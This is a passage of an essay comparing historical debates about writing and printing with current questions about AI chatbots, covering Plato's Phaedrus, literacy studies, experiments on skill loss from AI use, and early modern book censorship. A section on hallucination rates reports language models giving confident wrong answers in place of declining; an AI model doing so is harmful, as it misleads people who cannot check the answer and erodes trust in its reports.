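The British anthropologist Ruth Finnegan also challenged the thesis, by showing that people without writing have abilities thought to depend on literacy. The Limba of Sierra Leone, among whom she had worked, reflected on their own language and compared it with their neighbours' languages. She also pointed to Somali poets, who worked on their poems before anyone performed them and expected reciters to repeat them word for word. Ong had concluded that oral memory is rarely exact, drawing on studies of singers in Yugoslavia who recomposed their epics at each performance. Finnegan replied that practice varies between societies, and that a medium makes things possible without determining what people do with it.

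Brian Street, another British anthropologist, named the opposing views in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984). In what he called the "autonomous" model, literacy is a neutral skill with the same effects everywhere. Street instead proposed an "ideological" model, in which its effects depend on who teaches it, for what purpose and under whose authority. In Iranian villages in the 1970s, he found men who had learned to read in Qur'anic schools and adapted that skill to keeping accounts when the fruit trade boomed. They profited from this skill because there was a market and they were well placed in it.

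Goody later conceded that "implications" would have been a better word than "consequences" in the title of his paper with Watt. That seems about right, because writing by its nature fixes a text, but a tradition of criticism also needs copies in circulation, people with time to read them and some freedom to disagree.

### Was Plato wrong about memory?

People who say so usually mean that the Greeks took up writing and did not become stupid. The Vai results support a more exact claim. In one memory test, Scribner and Cole read out a list that grew from one word to sixteen, one word at a time, and asked people to repeat it in order after each addition. School students did best, and people who had learned the Qur'an by reciting it did better than readers of the Vai script and people who could not read. When people retold a story or recalled a list in any order, Scribner and Cole found no significant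 difference between the groups.

So people who could write did not have worse memories in general, which counts against Thamus if he meant that letters weaken memory as a whole. But the advantage in ordered recall came from practice, and Thamus was right in that respect, since someone who stops memorizing long texts will probably get worse at it. Vai readers are also a weak test, because they still did most things in their lives by talking. Nobody measured Greek memories before and after the alphabet, and Thamus cared more about understanding than about remembering lists.

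The same evidence is a problem for the optimists. New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy* reproduces a passage in which Goody also held that writing freed the mind from the problem of storage and let it study texts more abstractly. The Vai had a script for storing information, but it didn't make them better at abstract tasks. Fang, Tao and Li make the same inference from storage to thought in their argument about AI.

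### Societies that did without

Cahokia, near modern St Louis, shows that a city can do without writing, but not that any society deliberately kept writing out. At its height around 1100, it probably had more than ten thousand people, with rulers and great earth mounds. *No True Scotland*, by the blogger criticalmaas, cites it as a complex, hierarchical society that managed without writing. No evidence suggests that anyone there considered writing and turned it down.

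Most peoples never invented a script. Ong cites an estimate that, of the many thousands of languages people have spoken, only about 106 had enough writing to produce a literature. Because lacking a script is so common, it can't be a sign that a people refused writing. The Inca governed millions of people without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords, and they too seem to have had no script available to adopt before the Spanish arrived.

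The Druids, the priests of ancient Gaul, come closer. Julius Caesar reported that they thought it wrong to write down their teaching, though Gauls used Greek letters for accounts and other business. Some pupils spent twenty years memorizing the teaching. Caesar guessed that the Druids wanted to keep it from ordinary people and to stop pupils from trusting in letters and neglecting their memories. Thamus gives almost exactly the second reason. Caesar was a conqueror describing people he was fighting, but if he was right about the rule, the Druids excluded writing from one subject while it spread through the rest of life. Their teaching was lost when the last people who knew it died.

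### Scribes

Restricting who could read and write worked for much longer. In Egypt and Mesopotamia, a small class of trained scribes did most of the reading and writing for many centuries. Even a simplified Assyrian form of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of Mesopotamia, had about six hundred signs. Scribes called their craft a "secret treasure", and in one Egyptian text a student is told that writing will save him from hard labour. Kings mostly relied on scribes, though Ashurbanipal of Assyria boasted in the seventh century BC that he had learned the skill himself.

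Goody and Watt think the difficulty of these scripts created the elite, which then had good reason to keep things as they were. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because who got the chance to learn also depended on the social order. They themselves note that around the time of Hammurabi, in the eighteenth century BC, reading and writing cuneiform had spread beyond a small group. They also estimate that a reader of Chinese needs at least three thousand characters. Yet nearly all adults in China can now read, because the state put them through school.

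Scribes could limit entry to their own profession, but they couldn't stop neighbouring peoples from inventing simpler scripts. These scripts, which had signs only for sounds, developed mainly on the fringes of Egypt and Mesopotamia, among peoples who had no scribal class of their own to defend the old system. In the first millennium BC Aramaic, written in an alphabet of twenty-two letters, gradually displaced cuneiform in everyday use.

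### Choosing the letters

Korea is the clearest case of a ruler shaping writing by design. Educated Koreans wrote in Chinese characters, which suited Korean badly and took years to learn. King Sejong had an alphabet of 28 letters, now called Hangul, ready by about the end of 1443 and published it in 1446. He explained in the preface that many of his people had things to say but could not write them down. A scholar at his court said that a clever person could learn the letters in a morning and a slow one in ten days.

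In 1444, before King Sejong had published his new script, Choe Malli and several other senior scholars objected to it. They told him that only barbarians had scripts of their own, and that officials who could rise by learning a few letters would stop studying the Chinese classics. Sejong had argued that the poor would get fairer trials if they could read their own statements. The scholars answered that justice depended on the character of officials, not on the script. Their point was reasonable, but their own careers depended on knowing Chinese.

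Sejong overruled them but let the government keep using Chinese. Hangul spread instead through letters, translations of Buddhist texts and popular stories, often among women. In 1504 anonymous notices in Hangul attacked King Yeonsangun, a notoriously violent ruler, and he banned people from teaching or learning it. The ban did not last, and a coup removed him two years later. A script is hard to police when people can learn it at home in a few days, because there is no school for the government to close. The Vai script spread in the same way. But the officials' preference for Chinese held Hangul back more than the ban did. Korea's government made it an official script only in 1894, almost 450 years after Sejong.

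Turkey replaced its alphabet within months. Turks had long written in Arabic script, which shows few vowels, while Turkish has eight. In 1928 President Mustafa Kemal Atatürk set up a commission to design a Latin alphabet. Falih Rıfkı Atay, a journalist on the commission, recalled that colleagues wanted a transition of at least five years, and that Atatürk told them it would happen in three months or not at all. Parliament passed a law adopting the new alphabet on 1 November. Newspapers had to switch by 1 December and new books by the start of 1929.

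Turkey's change of alphabet worked partly because so few people had to relearn how to read. Only about one person in ten could read in 1927. By 1935 the figure was about one in five, though the government had also opened thousands of evening classes, so the new alphabet doesn't explain all of the increase. But within a generation most educated Turks could not read what their grandparents had written, which suited a government that wanted a break with the Ottoman past.

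Sejong and Atatürk both took it for granted that their countries would have writing, and fought over which script people would use and who would be able to read it. A state can settle those questions because it runs schools, licenses newspapers and chooses the script for its own paperwork. In the twentieth century, Azerbaijan's governments moved its people from Arabic letters to Latin, then to Cyrillic and back to Latin. None of them tried to stop people from writing, which would have meant giving up the government's own tax rolls, laws and army lists.

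Rulers have often tried to keep particular people from reading. South Carolina, for example, made it a crime in 1740 to teach an enslaved person to write. Colonists there used an alphabet that a child can learn, so the script was no longer difficult enough to exclude people, and excluding them required a law.

### How the Greeks lost a script

Greeks had used an earlier script before they adopted the alphabet. From about 1400 BC, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece kept accounts in Linear B, which had about ninety syllable signs and pictures for goods such as sheep and oil. The surviving tablets are almost entirely lists of livestock, workers, rations and offerings. Scholars who compare the handwriting find only a few dozen scribes at the palace of Pylos.

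Around 1200 BC the palaces burned, for reasons historians still argue about. The fires preserved the clay tablets by baking them, but the scribes' employers were gone, and within a few generations nobody on the Greek mainland could read or write. No one chose this reversal. Writing returned about four hundred years later, when Greeks borrowed letters from the Phoenicians. Greek-speakers on Cyprus, where writing had never depended on those palaces, went on to use a different syllabic script for centuries.

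Goody and Watt think the Mycenaeans lost writing because they used it little and it was closely tied to the palace. They doubt that Greeks could have lost the alphabet in the same way. Many of the earliest alphabetic inscriptions are names on belongings, epitaphs and casual graffiti, written by people who didn't depend on a palace for work.

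## Do Plato's objections apply to machines that answer back?

Thamus predicted that writing would weaken memory and make ignorant pupils look wise. Socrates added that a text can't answer questions, choose its readers or defend itself without its author. Researchers have begun to test Thamus's first prediction on AI by measuring what happens to people who work with a chatbot and then lose access to it.

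### Skills people stop practising

Most people use language models to solve problems, write and program rather than mainly to remember things, so the ability at risk is whichever one they hand over. In the usual experiment, one group practises with an AI system and another practises without it. Both groups then take the same test without the system.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four ninety-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version instructed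 to give hints and withhold answers, and some without AI.

During practice, the plain chatbot raised grades by 48 per cent and the version with safeguards raised them by 127 per cent. On the later test without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had no chatbot. The safeguards removed most of this harm but produced no lasting gain. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) point out in *Turning Errors into Successes* that students who used the version with safeguards learned no more than classmates who had practised with a textbook and notes.

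Adults show a similar effect after only ten to fifteen minutes with an AI assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people who had just lost their AI assistant solved 57 per cent of the final problems, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. But the trial excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that filter by copying its answers. When the second trial screened everyone beforehand, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. The evidence on persistence is weaker, because the AI group in the second trial left 10 per cent of the final problems unattempted, against 7 per cent in the other group, a difference that could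 easily be chance.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a good deal. In the second trial, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no assistant. The groups had done equally well on the screening test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

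Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found the same division among programmers. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant, and then gave everyone a quiz without it. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower and did not finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

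| What people did with the assistant | Time on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by handing everything over | 22 minutes | 35% |
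| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

With 26 people split six ways, the individual scores mean little, but the gap between the top three patterns and the bottom three is large.

These experiments were short. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in ordinary study, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving things around on a screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. For high school students it fell by 31.3 per cent, and for ten-year-olds it hardly changed. There was no such change in supervised tests, so students had not simply become quicker at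 word problems.

As far as the records show, the students had also learned less. On supervised questions that the platform assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student with an even chance of being right would drop to about 43 per cent. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be as small as 2 per cent or as large as 44. The records also don't show which students used AI.

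Some people seem to escape the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests. It links practice records that look AI-assisted to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Its explanation is that competitions that ban AI select people who used it to do more practice and turn away those who used it to do less.

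The study that got the most public attention is much weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. Eighteen used a chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tool. The chatbot users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes depend on one another, and they struggled to quote from their own essays.

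Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study designed like Kosmyna's needs about 159 people. They also object that her team counted the connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't show how active anyone's brain was. Kosmyna told Scientific American (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*) that people should not overinterpret the results and that the study did not show any "dumbness in the brain".

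One detail of it still helps in judging Thamus's objection. Stanković and colleagues note that the people who used a search engine, which is also an outside aid, could quote their essays as well as those who had no tool. Presumably this was because they had composed the sentences themselves. As with the Vai readers in Liberia, people keep the abilities they go on using, so an aid does little damage if it leaves the work to them.

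This makes the loss of skill mostly a contingent consequence, since a developer can design for hints and a student can ask for them. But the incentives favor relying on the chatbot, because asking it takes almost no money or effort. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when they gave up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

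### Who looks wise?

Thamus's complaint about false wisdom now applies to the machine as well as the pupil, because a model that lacks a fact may state a false one as confidently as a true one. *All evaluations*, a set of results from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a measure of this called the hallucination rate. The rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the factual questions it failed to get right. In the firm's reports of October and November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

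The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, out of those it doesn't get right. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16 has a hallucination rate of 60 per cent (24 out of 40), though only 24 per cent of all its responses are false.

Such a wide spread is good evidence that the amount of guessing isn't inherent in language models. If guessing simply followed from predicting text, both systems should do it about equally often. Developers can also change the rate quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88 per cent of the questions it failed, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate fell by 38 percentage points in the next version.

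A model can also reach a low rate by declining to answer almost everything. In September 2026 the lowest rate in the firm's table, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that few people would consult as an authority. But Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the strongest models that autumn, guessed on 11 per cent, so a capable model need not guess much. Even with this training, readers still can't tell from the wording whether a fluent answer is a guess, and a lower rate may make them less inclined to check.

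Even a chatbot that never guessed would give correct answers to students who could not have worked them out, and their ignorance would be harder to spot than if the answers were bad. In the ALEKS records, Rismanchian and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer to word problems rose by 85 per cent without supervision but fell by 25 per cent under supervision. A college that looked only at the unsupervised scores would conclude that its students were getting better at algebra.

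The students may be fooled as well. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that students in the Turkish experiment who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. This supports Thamus's prediction, and better models won't refute it. Supervised exams and spoken questioning would reveal what the students know, but they take up teachers' time.

### An answer with nobody behind it

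Unlike the painted figures in the *Phaedrus*, a chatbot replies. It can rephrase a point, give another example or respond to an objection, so Plato's best-known complaint no longer literally applies.

There is some evidence that being questioned by a machine helps people learn. Asher and colleagues recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for a fence around a field beside a river, and gave them three similar problems. After each attempt, people received the correct answer alone, a standard explanation, an AI-written explanation of their particular mistake, or questions from an AI tutor told to guide them and hold back the answer. People who were questioned corrected 64 per cent of their errors, although the researchers had predicted that the questioning would be a waste of time. On a later test of similar problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations above those who had read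 explanations, though the questioning had taken nearly twice as long. A gain of that size would move an average person from the middle of a group to about the 59th percentile.

The personalised explanations did no better than the standard one, and neither reliably beat seeing the correct answer. This is surprising if Plato's main objection to writing was that it gives every reader the same words. People did gain when the machine asked questions and they had to reply, which is consistent with Socrates' kind of conversation, where the teacher asks most of the questions.

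Chatbots normally wait for a question and then answer it, so a student who doesn't know what to ask gets little from them. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Students used it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI.

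A defender of chatbots can say that these are faults of design, and that a machine asking good questions would satisfy Plato. The opposing argument is that a chatbot's answers have no author, however good the conversation. Socrates wanted the author present because an author knows what he meant, can admit a mistake and has to live with having said it. Euclid of Megara, for example, could correct his notes of a conversation by going back to Socrates, who had taken part in it. When a reader asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model generates more text that fits the conversation. This text may explain the subject well, but it isn't the testimony of someone who held the view, and in another conversation the same model may generate a defence of the opposite view.

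The lack of an author matters more when the reader can't check the answer. Someone learning to set up an equation can check each step, so an explanation is no worse for having no author. But someone asking whether two medicines are safe together has to trust the answer, so it matters a great deal whether anyone will take responsibility for it.

People can supply the missing author, at least in part, by taking responsibility for what a machine says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website, after the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, in which 17 human tutors supervised every message from LearnLM, a Google model, and took responsibility for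 it. Pupils who had this help were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new kind of problem than pupils with a human tutor alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and it doesn't show how the model would have done unsupervised, but it does show that a school can use a machine that replies to pupils while a person remains responsible for its answers.

Plato's complaint that texts reach the wrong readers also applies differently to a chatbot, which can adjust to a beginner but only on the basis of what the beginner types. Most messages in the Khanmigo trial were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt. A good speaker in the *Phaedrus* has to recognise what sort of soul is listening, which is hard to do from one word. Adjusting to each person also has a drawback. Goody and Watt traced the growth of criticism to readers who could compare fixed texts, and two people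 who have each had a private conversation with a chatbot have no common text to argue over.

### When advice replaces the effort behind shared knowledge

Plato's pupils harm mostly themselves. In February 2026 Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published a model with two co-authors, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which the harm reaches everyone who relies on a common stock of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version of it. The reasoning goes like this:

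1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with this patient. Each makes the other more useful. A precise finding about one patient is worth little to someone who knows no medicine.
2. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. The doctor bears the whole cost of the effort, while the benefit of the second part goes mostly to other people. So doctors put in less effort than would be best for everyone, even before AI arrives.
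3. An AI system gives accurate advice about the patient. The doctor now gains less by working the case out, and makes less effort.
4. General knowledge wears away as people retire, forget and fail to keep up, and only effort replaces it.
5. With less general knowledge around, specific findings are worth less, which weakens the reason to make an effort still further. The AI's advice also gets worse, because it draws on the same stock.

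The fourth step can be written as a simple equation. If *G* is this year's stock of general knowledge, *δ* the share lost each year, *e* average effort and *λ* the amount each unit of effort adds, then next year's stock is (1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*. The stock stops changing when losses equal additions, at *G* = *λe*/*δ*. If a tenth is lost each year and effort halves permanently, the stock falls towards half its old level and gets halfway there in about seven years.

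The fifth step can turn this decline into a collapse. When the two kinds of knowledge depend strongly on each other and effort falls sharply as AI improves, the stock can settle at either a high or a low level. Once AI passes a certain accuracy, the high level is no longer stable and the stock falls to the low one. Better advice helps people today but reduces the stock later, so the model has a best level of accuracy, which can be lower than what engineers could achieve. Popular summaries claimed that more accurate AI is always worse, which the model does not imply.

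The argument depends on the assumption that AI replaces the private part of human effort and adds nothing to the common stock of knowledge. If AI systems also add general knowledge, the equation gains another term, and the stock can grow even while people work less. The assumption is false as a claim about every field, because AI systems have already proved open problems in mathematics and people have published the proofs. It can still be defended if general knowledge means what people understand well enough to interpret advice. A published proof that nobody understands then adds nothing to general knowledge, which is much the same view Plato held of books.

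Kallel and El Louadi put more weight on how sharply people cut their effort, which they say nobody has estimated. If professional pride, curiosity or an employer's rules keep doctors thinking, the collapse doesn't happen. The fall in study time on ALEKS suggests that students do cut their effort sharply. But students' algebra homework never added to shared knowledge, and doctors have stronger reasons to keep thinking than a student with a deadline.

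The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. According to Kallel and El Louadi, questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. These questions are the kind of public by-product that the model predicts will shrink. But the same reasoning may have moved to company wikis and private chats, and people who no longer spend an afternoon on a routine bug may be using the time to work on harder problems and share the results. A fall on one website isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

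### Is the chatbot part of the mind?

The philosopher Andy Clark was much more hopeful in 2025, when he applied the idea of the extended mind to generative AI. He and David Chalmers had proposed the idea in 1998, using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he carries everywhere. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind.

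On this view, Thamus drew the line between memory and reminding in the wrong place, and researchers who test people after taking away their chatbot make the same mistake. It is like judging Otto's memory without letting him use his notebook. If a programmer will always have an AI assistant, the fair test is how well the two work together.

That answer works well for skills that a person will never need alone, but less well for learners. *The AI extended student mind*, an essay by a teacher of first-year philosophy, describes students who, after studying Clark and Chalmers, called ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds. The teacher replied that it often takes away the struggle that makes education worth having. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) start from the extended-mind view but still see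 a risk that students will think less, because the AI is likely to do the thinking for them.

Otto's notebook also met conditions that a chatbot may not. It was always to hand and easy to consult, as a chatbot on a phone is. But Otto also trusted it without checking, which would be rash with a model that guesses on 59 per cent of the questions it fails. And he had accepted each entry as true before he wrote it down. A chatbot differs most from the notebook on this condition, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether it was necessary.

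The idea of the extended mind doesn't solve Acemoglu's problem either. A doctor and an AI system could together make excellent decisions for many patients without adding to medical knowledge. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind, which concerns what belongs to one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, which concerns how people and their tools divide a group's work. The loss in Acemoglu's model happens to the group, so a reply would have to show that the group keeps learning.

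### Keeping a thought and forming one

Otto's notebook gives back what Otto wrote in it, whereas a chatbot supplies sentences its user had not thought of. This is the largest difference between AI and the writing Plato knew. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for something between an intended act, which a person directs from within, and an extended one, in which outside things play a part. For example, a writer begins a sentence, the system offers an ending, and the writer accepts it. The writer may sincerely agree with the ending, but without the system would perhaps have written a different one, or realized halfway through that the sentence was wrong.

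The contrast is not absolute. People also form thoughts as they write, since a draft lets them see that two of their beliefs conflict, and readers have always picked up new ideas. But before language models, writers at least had to compose their own sentences.

Socrates allowed writing only as a reminder. Someone who asks a chatbot for an argument they have never considered is not being reminded, so his exception doesn't cover the most common uses of AI. A reader who thinks he was too strict about books will need some other reason to be relaxed about chatbots.

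It would cover people who work something out themselves before using the machine. Kosmyna and colleagues tried this order in a fourth session, when 18 participants swapped conditions. Those who had written without help in the earlier sessions and then got the chatbot remembered more of what they wrote than those who had started with the chatbot. With so few people, this is only weak evidence, but a proper test would be inexpensive.

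## Could anyone control the printing press?

For most of the history of writing, two copies of the same book differed slightly. Scribes made mistakes, later scribes copied them, and a long table of figures gained errors with every copy. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing ended this gradual buildup of errors, and that much of modern science and scholarship depended on the change.

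### Eisenstein and Johns on fixed texts

Eisenstein described three effects of printing. Books spread, so a scholar who had once travelled between libraries could own several authorities on a subject and notice where they disagreed. Texts became standard, so readers in Kraków and Lisbon could discuss the same diagram on the same page. Texts also became fixed, so corrections lasted. A printer could therefore improve a book with each edition, whereas hand copying tended to make it worse over time. For example, after Abraham Ortelius published an atlas in Antwerp in 1570, readers across Europe sent him corrections and new maps for later editions.

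Adrian Johns, another historian, objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press did not make texts stable by itself. Printers corrected pages partway through a run and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 differ from one another. Rivals published unauthorised editions with their own changes. A buyer in seventeenth-century London couldn't tell from the page whether a book was what its author had written, and relied on the bookseller's reputation and on the printers' guild, which kept a register of who owned each title. Johns thought that people had slowly made print trustworthy by policing one another, and that later readers wrongly credited the press itself.

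One of his cases concerns John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published Flamsteed's star catalogue against his wishes, in a version he thought they had spoiled. He later got hold of 300 of the 400 copies and burned them. Printing hundreds of copies had not settled which version astronomers should trust.

Eisenstein replied that printed books should be compared with manuscripts, which varied far more. She was right, and her account is easier to combine with Johns's than either of them supposed. Qadri and colleagues class identical copies as a structural consequence of the press, but on Johns's evidence, the structural consequence was only many similar copies. Whether readers could rely on those copies was contingent, because it depended on guilds, editors and courts.

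### Did print democratise knowledge?

People who promote AI often say that it will democratise knowledge as printing did. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the art historian Drimmer (2025) calls this a slogan presented as history. Drimmer points out that people pressed images and words onto surfaces thousands of years before Gutenberg, so the slogan must refer to his machine. But a press is useless without paper, roads and people who can already read, and German businessmen would hardly have paid for one without customers. If the slogan means only that more people could afford books, it describes a market. Wider ownership of a product doesn't always help democracy, and much of what printers sold was rubbish.

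This argument is mainly about words, and a more modest claim still holds. The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011). Thomas Platter, who had wandered penniless across Europe, started school at eighteen, worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for his books, and became a schoolmaster and printer. Cheap books made such a life easier, though most Europeans still couldn't read them. Drimmer also observes that people who compare AI to the printing press rarely say what AI's equivalent benefit would be.

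Dittmar, an economist, tried to measure how printing affected the growth of cities. He compared cities that had a press by 1500 with others, allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions. The two groups had grown at about the same rate in the century before. Between 1500 and 1600 the printing cities grew 60 per cent faster, which left them about a fifth larger than they would otherwise have been.

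Printers might have chosen cities that were already about to prosper, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle and spread out from there, so a nearby city was more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Cities near Mainz grew no faster than distant ones before printing, but they did afterwards. This method gives a much larger effect, 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century, though the true figure could be close to zero or well over twice as high. Distances from Paris, Venice, London, Amsterdam and Wittenberg showed no such effect, which gives some support to the method.

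Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants could use the new printed manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates. Any gain in inland cities was too small for Dittmar to distinguish from chance. The port result rests on only 45 cities, 16 of them with early presses, but it suggests that a press made a city richer mainly where people had a use for what it printed.

*How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017) uses the same distances and finds that a larger number of famous scientists and artists, but not of political leaders, were born in cities that adopted printing early. The study counts people as famous if they have a biography in Wikipedia or printed reference works, so printing may have made scientists easier to remember as well as more numerous.

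### Secrets, licences and lists

Gutenberg made the first attempt to restrict printing. The hard part was casting the type, which needed an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and he kept the method secret. Dittmar reports that when one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take a press apart before the heirs could get it. The first known instructions were published in 1540, but former apprentices had carried the method abroad long before then. By 1500 printers had set up in 205 cities. Equipment cost between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages, but no government or guild decided who could enter the trade.

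Popes tried to control what printers produced. In 1479 Sixtus IV let the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books, and in 1515 Leo X extended control to the whole Church by forbidding anyone to print anything without the approval of a bishop or inquisitor. Offenders faced excommunication, a fine of a hundred ducats, a year's ban on printing and the burning of their books. Leo's decree praised the invention itself, so he was trying to restrict printing rather than prevent it.

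Leo depended on bishops and princes to enforce his order, and many of them failed to do so. Two years after the order, Martin Luther began his attack on the Church. Soon, around 60 per cent of the books printed in German cities that turned Protestant were by authors the Church would later ban.

In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters in Paris attacking the Mass, King Francis I banned all printing in France on pain of hanging. He suspended the ban within weeks.

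Lists of banned authors were more practical, because a customs officer or bookseller could check books against them. The University of Paris issued the first formal list in 1544, and other authorities soon followed. In 1559 Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index of Forbidden Books, with about a thousand condemnations. More than half were of works that contained nothing against religion but whose authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and scholars protested, and a papal commission replaced the Index in 1564.

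*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) matched 2,118 banned authors against a catalogue of some 700,000 early editions. For each list of banned authors, it compared those authors with all others in cities within 500 kilometres, over the three decades before and after the list. The table gives the chance that a city's printers published a given banned author in a given decade, and how much that chance changed relative to authors not on the list.

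| List | Chance before | Change, all banned authors | Change, Protestant reformers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 points | −1.0 points* |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 points | 0* |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 1.7% | −0.4 points* | −0.1 points* |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1% | −0.6 points | +0.1 points* |
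| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 points* | −0.1 points* |

\* Could easily be chance.

The Paris list cut the printing of banned authors by about two-thirds. The effect of the Roman Index is less certain, because the number of editions did not clearly fall. Later lists had no measurable effect on Protestant reformers. Almost nobody around Rome was printing them by then, and their printers around Antwerp and Munich could presumably work in Protestant territory. Most lists had more effect within the issuing authority's own borders. The Spanish list of 1551 changed very little, and Becker and colleagues think this is because the Spanish Inquisition had been prosecuting printers long before the list appeared. Spain's restrictions on printing were probably the most thorough in Europe, even though the list itself had little measured effect.

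### Why Venice gave in, and what it cost

Venice shows that control of printing depended heavily on the local government. The city was one of Europe's largest printing centres, and until the 1540s it mostly ignored complaints from Rome. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024) explain in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that it could do so because it was on good terms with England and the Protestant princes of Germany. In 1547 Henry VIII died and the emperor Charles V defeated the princes. Venice needed new allies against the Ottomans, so it set up a court for heresy to please the pope.

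Comino and colleagues compared Venetian firms that had printed later-banned books with firms that had not. After the Index of 1559, the first group's output fell by about half relative to the second's. Around half of that gap came from other firms printing more. The steepest fall was in poetry, plays and stories in everyday Italian, although the censors' chief target was heresy. The first group also became less likely to publish living authors who had not been banned.

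The historian Ada Palmer argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship* that censorship was mainly meant to frighten writers. Inquisitors had to borrow police and prisons from local rulers, so they couldn't stop every book. But a public trial could discourage other writers from publishing. René Descartes, for example, withdrew a treatise he was about to publish when he heard that the Inquisition had condemned Galileo.

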